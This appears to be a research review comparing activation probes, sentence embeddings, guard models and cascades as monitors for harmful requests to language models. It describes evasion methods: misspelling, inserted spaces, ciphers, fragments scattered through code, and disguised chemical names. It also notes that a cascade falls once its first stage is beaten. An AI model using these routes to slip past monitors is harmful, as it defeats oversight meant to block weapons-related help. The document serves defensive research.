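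Misspelling also changes the tokens that an encoder or a language model receives. Deeper layers might be less affected, since a model can often work out the intended word from the context. *Latent Undertow* tested this by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard in 100 ordinary prompts. In three models, the activation at the misspelt token rotated by an average of 43° to 56°. For comparison, the final activations of two different prompts were about 35° apart in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

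The rotation showed no trend with depth, even though the Llama measurements ran from layer 8 to layer 31. Distance from the typo mattered much more, with the effect falling below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens at all four layers measured. This suggests that a typo near the token a probe uses is a problem for both shallow and deep probes, while a typo early in a long request may hardly matter.

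In the paper, David, Fomin and LeVi then tested probes on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In one test, they made about three small changes to letters, capitals and punctuation in each prompt, mostly near the end. In the other, they misspelt every second word. The table shows the percentage-point change in the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Probe | A few errors, mostly near the end | Every second word misspelt |
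|---|---|---|
| Last token of the message | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small neural network, mean over all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Maximum over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

The last-token probe fell from 97.4% to 85.4% in the first test, though its AUROC only fell from 0.998 to 0.993. A more complex classifier did not help, as a small neural network at the same token lost 12.5 points. Using more tokens helped when the errors in the message were close together. When the errors were spread over the whole message, averaging was the worst choice, probably because most of the averaged activations had changed.

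Training on misspelt prompts reduced the last-token probe's loss to 3.7 points. Adding about 30 tokens of fixed text after the message and probing at the end of that text reduced it to 0.6 points. The added tokens put distance between the typo and the probe. Since the effect of a typo also faded at layer 8, adding text might work for a shallow probe, but *Latent Undertow* has no results for probes at that depth or for any text-only classifier.

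Deliberately misspelling harmful words may reduce probe accuracy more. *Latent Undertow* reports that when Yu and colleagues (2026) altered the harmful keywords in AdvBench prompts, the accuracy of probes on four models fell from about 95% to about 80%. An exact keyword filter would miss every listed word altered this way, so the probes probably kept an advantage over it. A spelling corrector in front of the filter might remove much of that advantage.

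Heavy misspelling can also change whether a model refuses. In a separate check on three models, an AI judge found that the models still understood about 95% of altered prompts as the same request. But in 294 comparisons on harmful prompts, the response changed from an answer to a refusal 12 times and from a refusal to an answer 15 times. Most of the changes to an answer came from prompts with every second word misspelt. The monitor and the model's refusals can therefore both weaken on the same requests.

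#### Spaces and underscores between letters

Schwarz also tested a broadly trained probe on one of Qwen2.5-32B's later layers, using the 151 matched pairs on which the model had done better than the probe. Inserting spaces between the letters lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.824 to 0.732, and inserting underscores lowered it to 0.721. At a threshold that had caught 95% of the unaltered harmful requests, the probe caught 58% of those with spaces and 62% of those with underscores. The model still chose the more harmful request about 98% of the time, as it had before.

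The probe had access to only the first 64 tokens of each request, and every altered request was longer than that. If each letter becomes a separate token, 64 tokens cover only about a dozen words. The model seems able to read the altered text, but it received the complete requests. The probe may therefore have failed because it lacked the rest of the text, rather than because it cannot use what the model has read.

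The scores suggest that this cut-off mattered. After the change, the harmful and harmless requests had exactly equal scores in 12 of the 151 pairs, up from none, as they would if their first 64 tokens were identical. The probe could not have told the requests in those pairs apart, however well the model had decoded them. As a control, Schwarz put spaces only inside common function words, and the AUROC hardly changed, at 0.821. Few of these requests exceeded 64 tokens, so the control does not separate the effect of spelling from that of the cut-off. Repeating the test with a longer window would separate the two effects.

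Schwarz notes that software can remove regularly inserted spaces or underscores before any monitor runs. Against this kind of change, adding that step to a keyword filter may therefore help more than replacing the filter with a probe.

### Encoded text and the decoding condition

A cipher turns a request into text that is unreadable without the decoding rule. A keyword filter finds none of its listed words, and an encoder that cannot decode the cipher cannot place the text near others with similar meanings. A word-count classifier could learn a word's encoded form if that form never changed, but it would need labelled examples for every cipher. An activation probe has an advantage because the model it monitors may decode the text.

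He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained a linear probe on plain text to detect requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, using activations from all the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They then tested it on text encoded with five ciphers that replace or rearrange characters. The probe's AUROC was 0.999 on plain text but about 0.60 on encoded text, little better than guessing.

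The researchers then fine-tuned the model to read the ciphers and tested the same probe on the same encoded text. The AUROC rose to about 0.9885 (the abstract gives this as a lower limit and the introduction as an upper one). Only the model had changed, so the improvement must have come from it. Once the model could decode a request, its activations resembled those for plain text closely enough for the probe to work.

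An activation probe can detect the content of a request only if the model has decoded it. If the model cannot read a cipher, a missed request does little harm, because the model cannot follow the instructions either. The risk is greater when someone fine-tunes a model through a developer's service to teach it a private cipher. The best argument so far for using activations instead of a sentence embedding is that a probe benefits from what the monitored model has learned, whereas a separate encoder or guard model does not learn the cipher.

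A probe that He and colleagues trained only on English had an AUROC of 0.997 on other languages, the same to three decimal places as one trained on multilingual data. An English keyword list would miss most harmful requests in those languages. A multilingual encoder might do as well as the probe, but the researchers did not test one.

The near-perfect scores on plain text suggest that the dataset is easy. The cipher result is therefore good evidence that a request's topic becomes detectable after decoding, but not good evidence that its intent does.

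#### Why decoding should take layers

The probe used all layers together, so the experiment does not show which layers contain the decoded content. The model's structure suggests that the first few are unlikely to. To understand an encoded request, the model has to combine the characters of each word, recover the word and then relate it to the others. Each step needs the result of the one before, and a layer has only one attention block and one MLP. The model can skip most of this work with plain text, because many tokens are already whole words.

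A shallow probe would probably miss encoded requests that a deeper probe could detect. The number of layers needed for decoding is unknown and may vary with the cipher and the model. Researchers could find it directly by training a probe at each layer of the fine-tuned models.

A model may also decode a message while writing its reply, for example by writing out the plain text first. The prompt's activations might then contain no usable sign of harm at any layer, so the operator would need a monitor that also covers the reply.

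### Shallow probes and embeddings under the same changes

None of the studies reported here compares a shallow probe with a sentence embedding on the same altered requests. Liu and colleagues measured probes at every layer but had no embedding classifier. Schwarz trained word-count and MiniLM classifiers on the matched pairs but did not report their scores on the spaced text. The probes in *Latent Undertow* used only the final layer, and He and colleagues' probes combined all layers.

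A useful comparison would use the complete text and apply each kind of change to both the harmful and the harmless request in each matched pair. If only the harmful requests were altered, a monitor could succeed by detecting odd spelling or a fictional frame. Researchers would train a word-count classifier, an embedding classifier and a probe at every layer on the same unaltered prompts, then keep each threshold fixed and report missed harmful requests and false alarms for each change. Including a spelling corrector would show how much of any advantage remains after ordinary text cleaning.

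The outcome is hardest to predict for paraphrased and misspelt requests. On encoded requests, a shallow probe could beat the embedding filter only if the monitored model decoded the cipher within the first third of its layers.

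## Guard models, output classifiers and production systems

Besides word counts and sentence embeddings, the alternatives to a probe include running a guard model on the request or an output classifier on the reply. Both usually need far more computation than a probe, so it matters how much accuracy they add and whether an operator can use a lighter monitor to decide when to run them.

### Probes against guard models

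In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin compared a last-layer probe on Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Guard and with Llama-3.1-8B itself, prompted to judge whether an input was malicious. The probe was never trained on the dataset used to test it. The table shows the percentage of each kind of prompt that each monitor flagged. The probe's threshold is 0.9, which brings its false-alarm rate close to Llama Guard's.

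| Kind of prompt | Probe | Llama Guard | Prompted Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 64.7 | 97.4 | 85.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 59.5 | 28.9 | 60.0 |
| Instructions hidden in documents | 53.1 | 27.4 | 7.1 |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 68.7 | 15.2 | 31.8 |
| Harmless prompts | 3.7 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Llama Guard caught nearly all the direct requests, while the probe caught fewer than two thirds of them. On jailbreaks, the probe caught twice as many as Llama Guard. Part of each gap probably comes from the training data. Llama Guard's developers trained it to label unsafe conversations, which suits it to direct requests. Fomin trained the probe on many kinds of attack, including some from other jailbreak datasets. A guard model trained on the same attacks might catch as many jailbreaks as the probe, but the comparison does not include one.

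It does include two text classifiers that other developers had fine-tuned to detect prompt injection. One caught none of the direct harmful requests, and the other flagged 82% of the harmless prompts. The prompted judge's results depended heavily on its prompt. With four different prompts, the judge caught between 11% and 93% of a sample of hidden instructions, and its false-positive rate was 18.9% with the prompt that caught 93%.

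Llorente-Saguer ran three guard models on the evaluation set he had used for his probes, which consists mostly of direct requests.

| Monitor | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | Added time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean of 12 small models | 0.982 | 0.797 | 4 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.932 | 74 ms |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.998 | 0.996 | 50 ms |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.939 | 0.304 | 90 ms |

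The probe's 4 ms assumes that the monitored model is processing the prompt anyway. If the model runs only for the probe, the time is 26 ms. The probe and guard model times are only roughly comparable because the guard models ran on a faster graphics card, while the models the probes monitored were much smaller.

ShieldGemma's low score comes from harmless prompts that sound harmful. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless ones came from Alpaca, but only 15% to 31% when they were XSTest's safe prompts. WildGuard caught at least 97% in both cases. A guard model can therefore be as sensitive to alarming vocabulary as a simpler classifier, even though it is a large language model.

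The table also understates what probes can do, because his last-token probes on chat-formatted prompts averaged 91%, close to Llama Guard 3's 93%. The closest thing to a comparison between a shallow probe and a guard model comes from layer 5 of the 16-layer Llama-3.2 chat model. The probe there caught 86%, seven points less than Llama Guard 3, but ran on a model about an eighth of the size.

None of these comparisons uses the same base model and training task for the probe and the guard model. He et al. come closer, because they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as a classifier and also trained a probe on its activations. They report log-space AUROC, which puts the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10% to give more weight to performance at low rates. The classifier and the probe scored about the same on biology (82.4% and 82.2%). The probe scored higher on chemistry (76.3% to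 66.4%), and the classifier scored higher on a general collection of high-stakes conversations (74.0% to 66.5%).

### What the reply adds

An output classifier examines the model's actual response, which a request monitor has to predict from the prompt. A question about how a toxin acts, for example, might get a textbook paragraph or a production method. If the model refuses, the exchange does no harm, whatever the user wanted.

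The reply can also reveal a request hidden in the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes reconstruction attacks, in which the user scatters fragments of a harmful question through harmless text, for instance as the return values of different functions in a program. The user then asks the model to assemble the question and answer it. No passage in the prompt is harmful, but the reply contains the assembled question or its answer.

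Attackers asked the model to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with innocent terms such as "food flavorings", or to answer in metaphors. A classifier that judges only the reply can miss the harm because it does not have the prompt explaining the code. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, therefore built an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the prompt. It first checks the prompt and then rechecks the conversation as the model writes.

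People tested the exchange classifier by trying to find jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as a serious vulnerability if it got more than five of the questions answered with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. An older system with separate input and output classifiers had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had two in 226,000. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would be expected to produce about four, and chance would produce two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The two systems also guarded different Claude models. The result is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence about the size of the improvement.

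Concealment makes the model's answers worse because it requires extra work from the model. Two attacks of this kind lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%, respectively. A jailbreak that gets past every monitor may therefore still produce poor answers, although the difference between the two attacks suggests that people could find others that reduce accuracy less.

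A probe can do the same job if it covers the tokens of the reply. Attention lets each of these tokens draw on the whole conversation, so the probe can use the prompt without a separate step. Covering the reply might especially help a shallow probe. The model may need many layers to reconstruct a scattered question, but once it writes the question out, the words return to the first layer as ordinary tokens. An attacker can counter this by asking the model to put extra characters between the letters, as in one of Anthropic's examples. The published results do not show how well a shallow probe on the reply would perform.

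### Which layers the laboratories use

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how well probes and separate classifiers of several sizes detected prompts asking for help with biological weapons. The researchers trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and tested on unfamiliar disguises and on prompts that human attackers had used against other systems. The separate classifiers came from the same family as the monitored Claude model and cost about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much to run.

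The best linear probes, on intermediate activations, scored between the 2% and the 9% classifier at almost no extra cost. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest classifier, because a short harmful passage hardly changes the average of a long text. Cunningham and colleagues solved this with an exponential moving average. If s(t) is the probe's score at token t, the running score is

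m(t) = 0.5·s(t) + 0.5·m(t−1)

and the prompt's score is the highest value that m reaches. Suppose s is 1 for five consecutive tokens in a prompt of 1,000 and 0 everywhere else. The plain average is 0.005, but m reaches 1 − 0.5⁵, or 0.97. The drawback is that a single token with a score of 1 already raises m to 0.5.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind researchers found the same weakness in probes for cyberattack requests. The probes used one layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash and monitored only prompts. When the researchers hid attack requests in prompts containing whole code repositories, a mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of them and an attention probe missed 88%. Their preferred probe, which computes an attention-weighted average over each ten-token window and keeps the highest, missed 3%, although it was trained only on short prompts.

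They compared this probe with Gemini models instructed to detect attacks. The overall error in the table weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

| Measure | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall weighted error | 2.6% | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| False alarms, ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% | 25.5% |
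| Missed, short attack prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| Missed, attacks rewritten as narratives | 42.5% | 20.7% | 41.8% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the prompted models, and its overall error falls between theirs, though the uncertainty intervals are wide. It raised fewer than half as many false alarms as Flash on harmless security questions, so it must respond to more than a request's topic. But it missed twice as many attacks as Flash when a language model had rewritten them as narratives, which suggests that it depends more on how a request is framed. By January 2026, Google had put probes based on this work into public versions of Gemini.

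*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a later Anthropic probe that uses the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and covers the reply as well as the prompt. The researchers set each monitor to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and tested it on about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks. The probe almost matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small but complete language model, and beat a classifier a third of that size. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

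Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against the all-layer probe and more often when the probe used fewer layers. Probing every layer adds very little computation. A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, so probing all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B takes about 262,000 operations per token, compared with about 14 billion for the layers themselves. A laboratory that already runs the whole model therefore has little reason to restrict the probe to early layers.

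Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone and better than combining two language-model classifiers. The two language-model classifiers also ranked the jailbreak attempts more similarly to each other than the probe and the Haiku classifier did. A probe can thus improve on a strong text classifier when the two are combined, even if the probe alone is no more accurate. On Schwarz's matched pairs, by contrast, the text-only predictor was already nearly perfect, so there was little room for improvement.

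The laboratories compared their probes with language models, not with word counts or sentence embeddings. Their results show that probes can replace some compute-intensive classifiers, but not that a lightweight text-only classifier would have failed.

### How a cascade works

A cascade sends every exchange through a cheap monitor and only the suspicious ones through an expensive one. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* works as follows:

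1. As Claude processes the prompt and writes its reply, a linear probe scores each token and keeps a running average.
2. If the average stays below a low threshold, nothing else happens.
3. If it crosses the threshold, the system sends the exchange to the classifier built from Haiku 4.5.
4. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier.
5. If the combined score crosses a second threshold, the system blocks the exchange.

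Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025 without blocking anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. With the same low threshold and no second stage, the probe would have blocked everything it escalated.

The cost follows from a formula that Cunningham and colleagues give for two stages,

total cost = C₁ + f·C₂

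where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two monitors and f is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the second. In an earlier version of Anthropic's cascade, the first stage was a language model a third of the size of the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. With C₂ set to 1, its cost was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. With a probe as the first stage, C₁ is practically zero and the cost is 0.055, about an eighth as much. Anthropic measured the same reduction.

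| System | Relative computation | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and language model | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and certain. The security ranking is less certain, because one vulnerability in 198,000 queries is too little evidence to rank the last system above the others. No attacker found a jailbreak that made that system answer all eight questions in detail. Nobody in the paid testing programme found one for the cascade of two language models either, but experts working outside the programme later did, with the help of automated tools.

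Google's cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. The system treats requests that score below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper one as attacks. It sends only the requests in between to a prompted Gemini model. Sending 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone, again with wide uncertainty. The cascade can do better than both because the two monitors make different mistakes. For example, the probe may give a low score to a harmless request that the language model would have wrongly flagged, so the request never reaches the second stage.

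The same property is the main weakness of a cascade. The second stage cannot catch a harmful request that the first stage passes, so an attacker needs to defeat only the first. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this, and their attackers had not targeted the probes. Even without an attacker, a mediocre first stage misses many harmful requests. Under the normal-curve formula, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 catches only about 73% of harmful requests even when it escalates 5.5% of harmless ones, so a cascade built on it would miss at least a quarter of harmful requests, however good its second stage is.

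A cascade also changes what the first monitor needs to detect. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes OpenAI's two-stage systems, in which a fast classifier determines whether the content concerns a dangerous field such as biology, and a more compute-intensive monitor then judges whether it is harmful. The first stage needs to detect only topic, not intent. A shallow probe could do this, since topic is what early layers seem to represent best. A word-count classifier or a sentence embedding may also be good enough, at least for requests in plain language. The three laboratory studies do not compare a shallow probe with either of these as a first stage.

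### False alarms on technical terms

A biologist's ordinary questions share many words with requests for biological weapons. In April 2026, He and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, reported that probes of the kind in *Constitutional Classifiers++* raise false alarms when such words appear in harmless text. They attributed part of the problem to how the probes learn from labels that apply only to whole exchanges.

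The original method first averages the probe's token scores z(t) over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] / 16

In training, it then weights the error at each window in proportion to exp(z̄(t)). A harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, and this weighting avoids penalising the probe for low scores on that part. But it also concentrates training on the highest peak. If one window scores 6 and 99 others score −2, the window that scores 6 receives about 97% of the weight.

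He and colleagues replace this with the average of the K highest windows,

z_seq = (1/K) · Σ z̄(t), summed over the K windows with the highest z̄(t)

and they set K to 8. In the example, z_seq is (6 − 14)/8 = −1, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 27%. The single window at 6 would have given more than 99%. They also add a penalty for uneven window scores in harmless exchanges, which discourages isolated peaks. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges as well made detection worse, probably because real evidence of harm can be uneven too.

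The rule requires less agreement between windows than the example suggests, because windows start at every token and neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. One technical term with a very high score raises 16 windows in a row, and all eight of the highest may contain it. The rule therefore reduces the influence of a narrow peak without requiring eight separate pieces of evidence.

On the biology tests, He and colleagues report that their method improved the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate by 35.55% over the original. They probably mean percentage points, because the 16.80% gain they report in log-space AUROC is the difference between 65.35% and 82.15%. Averaging the highest windows accounts for 13.5 of those 16.8 points, and the penalty accounts for the rest. Ordinary AUROC rose only from 0.974 to 0.982.

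The gain was much smaller elsewhere. Log-space AUROC rose by 1.6 to 7.9 points on chemistry, depending on the model, and by about one point or less on general high-stakes conversations. He and colleagues also wrote 448 harmless prompts that contain dangerous biological terms in settings such as crossword clues, translations and typing corrections. Every probe, including the new one, did worse on these prompts than on the main biology tests, and the fine-tuned classifier's score fell by a similar amount. On these prompts, the new probe beat the original by only 1.5 points of AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B and 2.7 on Qwen3-8B. Most probes also flagged questions about a video game in which the player spreads a disease.

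These probes use all the model's layers, so access to deep layers does not prevent a monitor from reacting to keywords. A shallow probe has less context to correct that reaction and may well do worse, although He and colleagues did not measure scores by depth.

### What stopping early saves

A probe on layer 8 of a 32-layer model gives its verdict after a quarter of the prompt computation, so each blocked request saves the other three quarters. Requests that pass save nothing. With a share q of requests blocked, the saving is therefore

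0.75 · q

of the computation spent on prompts. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the probe blocks exactly those, the saving is 0.075%. As a share of all computation it is smaller still, because the model also has to write replies. A last-layer probe can prevent the reply to a harmful prompt too, so that part of the saving does not depend on stopping early.

False alarms inflate the apparent saving in computation. At a 1% false-positive rate, the system blocks about 11 requests in 1,000 and saves 0.8% of the prompt computation, but ten of those 11 are requests it should have answered.

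The alternatives can be compared by the number of operations they need per token. Llama-3.1-8B has about 7 billion parameters in its layers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses the common estimate of two operations per parameter and token, which gives 14 billion operations per token for Llama. A six-layer MiniLM encoder has about 11 million parameters in its layers and needs about 21 million operations per token, or 0.15% as many. A guard model of Llama's size needs the same number of operations as Llama. The table assumes 1,000 prompts of equal length, one of which is harmful and blocked, with no false alarms. One unit is the compute needed to run one prompt through all of Llama's layers.

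| Monitor | Added cost | Saved on the blocked prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last layer | about 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Probe on layer 8 | about 0 | 0.75 | 999.25 |
| MiniLM, before the model starts | 1.5 | 1 | 1,000.5 |
| Guard model, before the model starts | 1,000 | 1 | 1,999 |

The shallow probe uses the least compute, but its advantage over the sentence encoder is only about one part in 800, and its advantage over the last-layer probe is smaller. These differences are too small to matter if one of the monitors is even slightly more accurate. Only the guard model uses a lot of compute, and an operator can avoid most of it by running the guard model only on requests that another monitor has flagged.

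Stopping early saves more computation when the system blocks a large share of its traffic. If a service under sustained attack blocks one request in five, a probe on layer 8 would save 15% of the prompt computation.

The compute saving is also large when the early layers belong to a separate classifier, as in the truncated models that Sawtell and colleagues tested. An operator without access to the main model's activations could run the first eight layers of an open model on every request. This takes a quarter of the compute of a guard model the size of the full open model, but more than 150 times as much as MiniLM. To justify the extra compute, it would have to detect considerably more than a sentence embedding does.

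In a cascade, an early verdict can save time instead of computation, because the second monitor can start on a suspicious prompt while the main model runs its remaining 24 layers. Harmless users whose requests the first stage escalates then wait less.
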